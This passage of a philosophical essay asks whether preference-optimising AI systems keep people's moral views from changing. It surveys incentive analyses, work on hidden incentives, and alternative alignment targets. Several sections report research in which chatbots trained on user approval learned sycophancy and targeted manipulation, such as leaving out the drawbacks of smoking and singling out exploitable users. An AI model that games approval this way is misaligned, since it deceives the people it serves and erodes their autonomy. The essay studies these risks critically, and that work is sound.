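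The final objective has the opposite problem. If sheltered Ruth approves of having been sheltered and exposed Ruth approves of having been exposed, the AI can satisfy the objective either way, and it scores best by producing the version of Ruth who approves more strongly. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with preference learning, because people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, so the chatbot can gain by persuading them, for instance through flattery or an authoritative tone.

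A better formula might not solve the problem. In another example, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is slumped on the sofa. Tired Diana hates the nudges, energised Diana wants them, and the numbers are the same as in Bob's table. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, and no rule based only on the numbers can do both.

### Doing nothing as the baseline

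Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences someone if her judgements develop differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing. Keeping an attitude unchanged therefore counts as influence if it would otherwise have changed. If Ruth's colleague was going to tell her about prisons anyway, a system that keeps her at A influences her, while one that exposes her to the same objections may not. If nobody was going to mention prisons, the system that exposes her to the objections influences her, while the one that keeps her at A may not.

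This makes the baseline important, and it is often hard to define. In a clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues have to decide what a feed that "does nothing" would show. They choose ordinary news and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. It would be even harder to say what Ruth would believe if she had never used a feed or a chatbot.

Their definition also covers by-products. They imagine an AI that is rewarded only for acting randomly. They say the objective creates an incentive for influence if the random actions happen to change people, even though the change adds nothing to the score. They contrast this with a narrower definition from earlier research, under which an incentive exists only if the AI could score differently by setting people's judgements directly. The narrower definition is more useful for separating by-products from benefits. Changing Ruth from A to B, with everything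 else the same, would lower her satisfaction from 1.0 to 0.6, so a system that maximises satisfaction gains by keeping her at A.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is meant to avoid choosing between a person's possible selves. A policy is acceptable only if every possible self rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, and the AI must follow an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy improves on. This allows influence that all the possible selves would welcome. But ordinary Bob objects to conspiracy theories however the AI presents them, so in his case the AI may only do nothing. Moral disagreements are likely to produce the same result. If Ruth with attitude A would resent the objections, the AI can't raise them, even if Ruth with attitude B would be grateful.

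Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this is too conservative, since systems that people use every day will inevitably shape what they want. They propose letting a system pursue people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit, which *Constructive Alignment* calls "bounded influence", caps how far and how fast people's preferences may move away from where they would have gone under a baseline policy. If we count each month in which Ruth's attitude differs from the baseline as 1, the limit is

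Σₜ d(attitude with the system, attitude with the baseline) ≤ cap

Suppose the limit is 2. If she would have reached B in the second month without the system, sheltering her from the objections scores 4, which is over the limit. But if she would have stayed at A, it is exposing her to them that exceeds the limit. The limit therefore guards against stasis only when the baseline already includes the objections. It may also rule out some good influence, because a strong argument can change someone's mind a lot in an afternoon.

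### Looking further ahead

A designer might try to remove the incentive by making the system short-sighted, but Carroll and colleagues show why this doesn't always work. If the system's score ignored every month after the first, it would gain nothing from Ruth's later attitudes, but the score would also miss later harms. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks today but loses users' trust later, so only a short-sighted system gains from it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon also gives a system more ways to influence people and more time to make up for short-term losses. It could also make it worthwhile to encourage addiction, which takes time to develop.

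A short horizon can cause stasis too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hearing the first objection lowers Ruth's satisfaction by 0.1 that month, but that her satisfaction is 1.2 a month with B and only 1.0 with A. A system that looks one month ahead shelters her from the objection, because 1.0 is more than 0.9. A system that looks two months ahead exposes her to it, because 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1 is more than 2.0.

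Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about actions that can permanently switch a person from one cognitive state to another. If her average real-time reward after the switch would be higher than the best she could have without it, then over a long enough period the AI always gains by switching her, because the higher reward eventually outweighs any one-off loss, such as the 0.1. For moral attitudes, this means a far-sighted system favours whichever attitude scores higher in the long run, whether or not people have good reasons to hold it.

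### Incentives that training can reveal

A system meant to be short-sighted can still end up acting as if it looked ahead. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present when some behaviour would raise a system's score, and hidden when the system wouldn't learn that behaviour however long it trained. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the system is scored in the same way.

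The researchers tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an AI plays against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round but raises it by 1 in the next. They told the AI to count only the current round, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that had cooperated earlier tended to be doing well at selection time, so they were more likely to survive. With large populations, the AIs often learned to cooperate.

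Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where a recommender predicted which type of article each user would click. They assumed that people become more interested in whatever appears at the top, and that they visit more often if they like it. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the visits usually came from a single type of user.

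Russell argues that algorithms make people more predictable by changing their minds. In this simulation, predictability also rises because other users leave. If dissenters leave a site, its users might seem to have stopped changing their minds, even if each remaining user is as open to reasons as before.

The researchers tried moving each recommender between several copies of the site, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the simpler tests, but not on the simulated news site.

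Something similar could happen at a company that trains a chatbot on ratings of single answers but then keeps whichever version brings back the most users after thirty days. The selection would reward longer-term effects even though the training doesn't. If people return more often when their attitudes have hardened, the company could select for hardening without knowing it. This is only an analogy, and probably a weak one if the company compares just a few versions, since Krueger and colleagues saw more of the effect with larger populations and more frequent selection.

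### What chatbots learn from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Two of their settings show the difference between a by-product and a benefit.

In one experiment, users asked about politics and rated a single reply. The model tended to agree with them before training, and by the end of training it agreed with even the most extreme views. Each conversation ended with the rating, so making a user more certain afterwards couldn't increase the model's reward. If real people hardened their views after such a conversation, this would be a by-product of rewarding agreement.

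In the other, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. The model replied, the user decided, and the conversation continued. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated later replies more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. It gained by changing what users did, even though the conversation had only two turns. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. Other language models played all the users.

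They also found that when only 2 per cent of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved well with nearly everyone else. An experiment that measured only a chatbot's average effect on openness to reasons could therefore miss a small group whose views the chatbot was hardening. Continued safety training and filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

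Real people's preferences can also change in ways that suit a chatbot's maker. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next such conversation. They chose straight after talking to the AI, so the effect may not last, and the result doesn't show that anyone had trained the AI to produce it. But a company that maximises retention would benefit from the change, and it might mean that Ruth no longer hears a friend's objections.

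A company could test whether a real system gains from moral stasis by showing good objections to a random group of users, as researchers would to detect stasis, and then tracking all users' ratings and return visits for several months. There seem to be no published figures from such a test, so we don't know whether A or B usually scores higher.

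## Would a better-specified preference target remove the risk?

If an AI system can score higher when people's moral views stay the same, its makers could score it on something better, but moral revision could still stall. Philosophers, researchers and companies have proposed several replacements for clicks and ratings, and most would narrow the gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. Under any of these, people can sincerely want, approve of or agree on arrangements that keep them from encountering new reasons.

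Ruth asked for thoughtful posts from the other side and then tapped on insults. The five main proposals would record different things about her.

| Target | What it would record about Ruth |
|---|---|
| Long-term satisfaction | Whether she is glad, months later, that she used the system |
| Second-order preferences | That she would like to stop wanting the insults |
| Idealised preferences | What she would want if she knew what prisoners know |
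| Preferences about process | That she wants evidence, and not flattery, to change her mind |
| Norms for the system's role | What a good assistant owes her, whether or not she wants it |

### Satisfaction over months

After withdrawing the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also planned to let users choose between several default personalities.

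This target deals well with regret. If Ruth enjoys an hour of insults and feels worse for it the next day, a survey at the end of the month can detect that, while her taps and instant ratings would miss it. The survey could also detect the harm if she follows flattering advice and falls out with her sister.

Training a chatbot on such surveys is hard. By June, Ruth has read thousands of answers, and her rating doesn't show which of them made her glad or sorry. The company would probably have to train a model to predict June's rating from immediate signals, such as thumbs-up and return visits. That prediction is another proxy, and the chatbot would learn to score well on it.

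Even a perfect measure of long-term satisfaction can reward stasis. Ruth can't regret missing a prisoner's letter that she doesn't know about. In the invented example where caring about prisons made her less satisfied, each month added to the system's time horizon strengthened the case for sheltering her. A longer horizon favours revision only when people end up more content with their new attitudes, and after many moral changes they don't. Someone who comes to believe that farm animals suffer terribly may lose sleep over it without wishing she had stayed ignorant, but a measure of her contentment would reflect only the lost sleep.

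### What developers now promise about engagement

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules that go beyond preference satisfaction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

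*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), sets a similar rule for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they add something to our lives and not because we feel compelled to. The company accepts reliance on Claude if users "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

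Both rules allow long conversations, and both depend on a judgement about which conversations do people good. Anthropic's test of reflection is already a kind of idealised preference. In Ibrahim and colleagues' last study, 54.6 per cent preferred the sycophantic chatbot, which suggests that a chatbot might seem like a trusted friend without being a good one.

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's view that a model fails people if it "optimizes for immediate approval", but also undermines their agency if it privately decides what they really want. So the model may point out that a user might regret sending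 an angry email, but it may not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should report what both supporters and critics of the decision say. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can still ask for a slant, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

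People who would never ask for one-sided answers may still reward them, which could matter for moral stasis. As thezvi remarks, a model optimised only for a thumbs-up would give the Democrat a slanted answer. Under OpenAI's rule, Ruth gets both sides unless she asks for only one. But the rule can't help with questions she never asks, such as those about prisons.

These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models don't always behave that way. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Model Spec. It reports broad improvement over time, though it says a small part of this comes from judging older models by newer rules.

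### The wish to be challenged

The woman who lost sleep over farm animals preferred caring about them to not caring, which is a preference about her own preferences. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt illustrated such second-order preferences with an addict who wants a drug but wants not to want it. Frankfurt was most interested in which of their desires people want to act on. When this addict takes the drug, he does something he wants to do, but he acts on a desire he would rather not act on.

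This gives designers a reason to trust the box Ruth ticked over her taps, because the box may show which desire she wanted to act on, while her taps show only which one she did act on.

Frankfurt also imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but does not want to take it. Ruth might similarly want to feel the pull of her opponents' arguments, perhaps to get better at answering them, without wanting them to change her mind. She would tick the same box whether or not she wanted to be persuaded.

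Preferentists' best reply to the fear of moral stasis appeals to second-order preferences. They can argue that most people want to be able to change their minds when they have good reason to. That is itself a preference, so a system that keeps people's attitudes from changing fails to satisfy it. On this view, moral stasis is a sign that the system measured preferences badly, and the solution is to measure them better. The reply doesn't assume that moral facts exist. It also applies when a chatbot selects evidence to suit someone's hunch, since hardly anyone who asks whether long prison sentences reduce crime wants to hear only about the studies that support her view.

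The reply fails for people who don't have the wish. Suppose a man asks his assistant to help him keep his faith and never to test it. A preferentist can accept that the assistant does him no wrong by agreeing. But if most people in a country felt the same way about their views on the treatment of prisoners, the country could be in moral stasis even though most citizens' second-order preferences were satisfied. The preferentist could add that the prisoners' preferences count too, and might outweigh everyone else's wish for peace of mind. That would be a good argument for better prisons, but it wouldn't require the system to change anyone's views on how prisoners should be treated.

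A user's wish to be challenged may also be too weak to change what the system does. In the five-month example, a system that maximised Ruth's satisfaction would expose her to objections only if her openness was worth more than 0.32 a month. Even a stronger wish can have no effect if the system considers one answer at a time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ruth would gain 1.0 over a year from having faced at least five serious challenges to her views, and that the annoyance of each challenge reduces that gain by 0.1. Facing five would leave her better off by 0.5. But the first challenge alone brings only the 0.1 loss, so a system that scores each answer separately would never challenge her.

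A system that plans for the whole year would start to challenge Ruth's views, but it would pick the five challenges that annoy her least. She might hear excellent objections to her views on parking charges and none to her views on prisons. Feeds ranked by a user's chosen values have a similar weakness, because someone who chooses openness may mostly see posts by people who praise openness.

Developers also have to decide how firmly to hold people to such wishes. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case from the new Model Spec in which someone has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If that person later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask one question and place the order if they confirm. It shouldn't ask anything if they want cupcakes for their child's class. thezvi thinks people should be able to set stricter limits on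 themselves than this.

If Ruth asked for regular challenges in January and told the assistant to stop in March, a similar rule would have the assistant check with her once and then stop. A rule that held her more tightly to her January request would keep the challenges coming, but it would also enforce the request of a recent convert to a political movement who asks his assistant never to let anyone talk him out of his new views.

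The philosopher Gary Watson raised a more basic objection in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order desire is still only a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the desires it is about. Ruth might also have a third-order desire to take open-mindedness less seriously.

### What a better-informed Ruth would want

Designers could ask what people would want under better conditions, instead of appealing to ever higher-order preferences. Li describes ideal preferences as the desires people would have if they were rational and informed. Philosophers have disagreed about what being rational and informed involves.

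In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt imagined someone who repeatedly and vividly reminds himself of the relevant facts, and called the desires that survive this rational. He ruled out the influence of prestige and loaded language, so his test would exclude a flattering chatbot. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asked what a fully informed version of someone would want the actual person to want. His dehydrated traveller, Lonnie, craves milk, but a better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids, which would do him more good. David Lewis linked idealisation to second-order preferences in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He thought that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully as we could.

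Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that agreed with each other.

These targets resolve conflicts between engagement and stated wants by treating neither as decisive. If Ruth were better informed, she might want none of the insults, and she might also want things she would never think to mention in a survey.

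Moral revision could still stall, because an idealised target can reflect moral reasons that Ruth herself hasn't responded to. Suppose a system correctly works out that a fully informed Ruth would want better prisons. It could help improve them while still showing her the news she likes. The prisoners would be better off, but Ruth's attitude would be the same. One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to allow for moral growth, but in his proposal the machine can work out much of that growth on people's behalf. If it misjudged where their values would lead, people who had stopped thinking about the question would be unlikely to notice.

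There may also be no single answer to what Ruth would want. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that experience of one kind of life can change how someone reacts to the next. If Ruth spent a year among prisoners and then a year among victims of crime, she might form different views than if she had done the reverse. Someone has to decide the order and which facts are relevant.

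A moral realist can say that the right procedure for idealising preferences is whichever one leads to the moral truth. If there are no objective values, people can only use their current attitudes to choose the procedure that is meant to improve on those attitudes. Ruth might prefer Brandt's procedure, while her neighbour prefers one in which believers reflect on scripture, which will probably leave him with most of the views he started with. Yudkowsky built this circularity into his definition, under which the machine extrapolates people's wishes in the way they would wish it to. An anti-realist needn't reject the definition for being circular, since on her view every choice depends on someone's attitudes. But she can't claim that idealisation makes the target independent of people's current attitudes, because people use those attitudes to choose the procedure.

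Idealisation also moves away from what made preference satisfaction attractive. A person can object when a system gets her actual wishes wrong, but she has much less standing to contradict a claim about what a wiser version of her would want. Yudkowsky distinguished between conclusions that people would readily accept after an explanation and ones too distant for them to follow. The more distant the conclusion, the more acting on Ruth's idealised preferences looks like overruling her. OpenAI's new rule about guesses and decisions is meant to avoid this danger, but it leaves Ruth where she is if she declines to reflect.

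### Which moment's preferences?

Any idealisation has to start from something people have said or chosen, and their answers can change within days. Keswani and colleagues, who had people choose between kidney patients, ask whether an AI should follow the earlier answers, the later ones, some combination, or neither.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 132 of those completed all five sessions. In the easiest two of the six repeated cases, seven of the eight features favoured one patient. In another two, each patient had the advantage on two features and the rest were equal. In the hardest two, each had the advantage on four.

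To estimate how hard a person found each case, the researchers used a model in which the odds of choosing patient A over patient B depend on a weighted sum:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)

A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on a feature F, such as years of waiting, and β_F is the weight the person gives that feature. A chatbot's reward model uses the same formula, except that here the score is split by feature. With this formula, a person's answers can vary even if her weights never change, so much of the switching between sessions could be noise around fixed preferences.

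A better test is whether the weights themselves shifted. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that two models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). They then split participants at the median on two measures, the steadiness of their answers and the steadiness of their models. On both measures, 147 people were steadier and 153 were less steady. A median split would have classed about half of the participants as less steady on each measure however consistent everyone was.

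The difference still affected how well an AI could learn from them. When the researchers trained a model on some of one person's choices and tested it on the rest, its error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. For the least steady group, models trained on a single session also tended to get worse at predicting choices as time passed. This decline was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons and narrowly missed significance in the fourth.

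People with steady answers came to rely more on the features they thought most important. They may have been getting tired, in which case their first session is the better record of what they care about. Or practice may have helped them work out what mattered, in which case the last session is better. People with unsteady answers took many features into account throughout. If they hadn't yet formed a preference, Keswani and colleagues suggest showing them more cases and aligning the AI with the view they eventually reach. If they believed each case deserved careful thought, the AI could follow their current preferences and point out where they had contradicted themselves.

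Averaging someone's answers doesn't avoid the choice between earlier and later ones. Suppose Ruth first gives a patient one point for each child and later switches to one point for each year of waiting. Patient A has three children and hasn't waited, B has no children and has waited three years, and C has two children and has waited two years. Ruth would choose A in the first session and B in the last. An average of her two rules gives A and B 1.5 points each and C 2 points, so the system would choose C. That may be a reasonable compromise, but Ruth didn't put C first under either rule.

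People without medical training made these hypothetical decisions over about two weeks. Over a lifetime, more of the changes will presumably come from new experiences and fewer from fatigue, so the choice of moment will matter more.

### Does updating the target help?

A target that stays fixed treats each later change in Ruth's views as an error. The natural remedy is to keep asking her. Suppose a system assumes that Ruth's concern for prison conditions is m, on a scale from 0 to 100. After each survey, it moves that number a fraction k of the way towards her latest answer, x:

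new m = (1 − k)m + kx

Let k be the weight the system gives to the user's latest survey answer. If k is 0, the target never changes. If k is 1, the target copies her latest answer, including any effect of tiredness. A value in between filters out noise but responds slowly. With k at 0.2, random variation in her answers produces only a ninth as much variance in the target. But after a lasting change of mind, the target moves only two-thirds of the way to her new preference in five surveys.

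Updating works much less well if the system has shaped the answers. Suppose that without the system Ruth would have reached a concern of r, but the system's choice of news and arguments pulls her most of the way towards what it already assumes about her:

x = 0.1r + 0.9m

If r is 80 and m is 30, Ruth answers 35. The company sees a 5-point error in its target and corrects it, but the true gap is 50. Even if the company copies her latest answer every time, the gap shrinks by only a tenth with each survey and takes seven surveys to halve. With k at 0.2, halving the gap takes about 35 surveys. If the system's pull were complete, Ruth would always answer m, and the company would seem to have understood her perfectly.

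The numbers are invented, and a pull of 90 per cent is probably far stronger than that of any existing system. The experiments with feeds and chatbots found much smaller shifts. But the example shows why a good match between a system and its users' answers isn't evidence that the system has left their attitudes unchanged.

Surveys can influence people too. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people like a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the two figures carry the same information. People also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A company that asks Ruth every month to choose between two views of prisons might strengthen whichever view she picks first.

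So asking more often isn't enough. The company needs evidence about r, which it could get from a random group of people who go without the system for several months. It could also ask Ruth again after someone outside the system has given her a serious objection. Neither method is perfect, because the people around Ruth or the group may use the system too.

### Preferences about how views change

Designers could ask people which kinds of change they accept, instead of trying to record the right attitude at the right moment. Ruth might say that she wants evidence and other people's experiences to change her mind, but not flattery, repetition or a biased selection of facts. Her distinction is close to the one between responding to reasons and merely drifting. Her answer would also settle the conflict between her taps and her ticked box, since she doesn't accept a feed of insults as a way of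 forming new opinions.

A rule that only forbids bad influence doesn't prevent stasis, however. A system can keep flattery and biased facts away from Ruth by never mentioning prisons. She would also have to ask it not to withhold good reasons, and to raise them unprompted. The system would then have to choose from thousands of possible causes, and whoever designed how it chooses would have a lot of power over what she came to care about. If Ruth chose the topics herself, she would leave out the ones that had never occurred to her.

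The system also can't rely on Ruth to report whether it kept to her rules. The people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic chatbots, so they would probably have approved of the process that misled them. It would be better for an outside auditor to check what the system showed her. If six of the ten existing studies find that long sentences don't reduce crime, the auditor can check whether the system showed Ruth roughly that mix. A fair mix of prisoners' and victims' experiences would be harder to define.

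Some people will choose rules that keep them from revising their moral views. A man who lets only his pastor change his moral views has a preference about process, and a system that satisfies it may leave his views unchanged. He could revise the rule, but if he follows it, only the pastor can persuade him to. Ruth's rule is more open, because an argument from anyone could convince her that she had been relying on the wrong kind of evidence.

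### Norms and steering

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences as the target with norms suited to an AI system's social role. They argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. A narrow system would follow criteria for its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these norms.

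Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors focus more on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A company that pooled both groups' ratings of an AI's answers would lose that difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related complaint that current training methods confuse people's judgements about a particular norm with their overall preferences. For example, a rater might judge one of two answers to be more honest but still prefer the other.

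Role norms therefore depend on neither engagement nor stated wants. A good teacher corrects an essay its author was proud of, and a good librarian stocks books that most readers will never request. If people agreed that a good assistant sometimes mentions an overlooked person's point of view, Ruth's assistant could tell her about prisoners without evidence that she wanted it to.

But the people who agree on the norms bring the attitudes of their time. In a society of masters and servants, they might have agreed that a good assistant never questions its master. Kenward and Sinclair's fear of encoded consensus therefore applies to negotiation as well as to market research. Negotiation could at least include prisoners, whom a survey of users may never reach. Li warns that the results could still depend on which communities have the means to take part, so the people whom current attitudes ignore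 might again have the least influence.

An agreement can also be harder to change than a preference. Ruth can change her mind alone in an afternoon, but a norm that took several groups years to negotiate may stay in force because none of them wants to reopen it. They could set the norm to lapse unless they renew it. Agreement spreads the choice among more people, which makes it harder for one group's attitudes to decide everything, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider.

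Kanwal and Tran propose governing how preferences develop instead. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, the commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. Ruth's taps belong to the first layer, and her wish to be a fair-minded reader belongs to the third. A system that satisfied her short-term wants at the expense of that commitment would fail by their standard even if she never complained.

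Besides limiting how far a system may move people, they want values to develop in ways that are coherent, that people endorse on reflection, that rest on sound information and that leave people able to act when the future is uncertain. The requirement of sound information guards most directly against stasis, because a system that withheld relevant facts would violate it. The coherence requirement could encourage stasis. Someone who has just begun to doubt her view of prisons will probably hold inconsistent opinions for a while, and a system that gave too much weight to coherence might help her settle back into the old ones.

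Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions already shape people's values on purpose, as when moral education teaches fairness and tolerance. That is a fair defence of steering in general, but moral education has checks on it. Teachers disagree with each other, parents can complain, and pupils can later vote for a different curriculum. A company that steers the values of hundreds of millions of people through one model lacks these checks unless somebody adds them, and much of the pressure to add them would have to come from people whose values the company was already steering.
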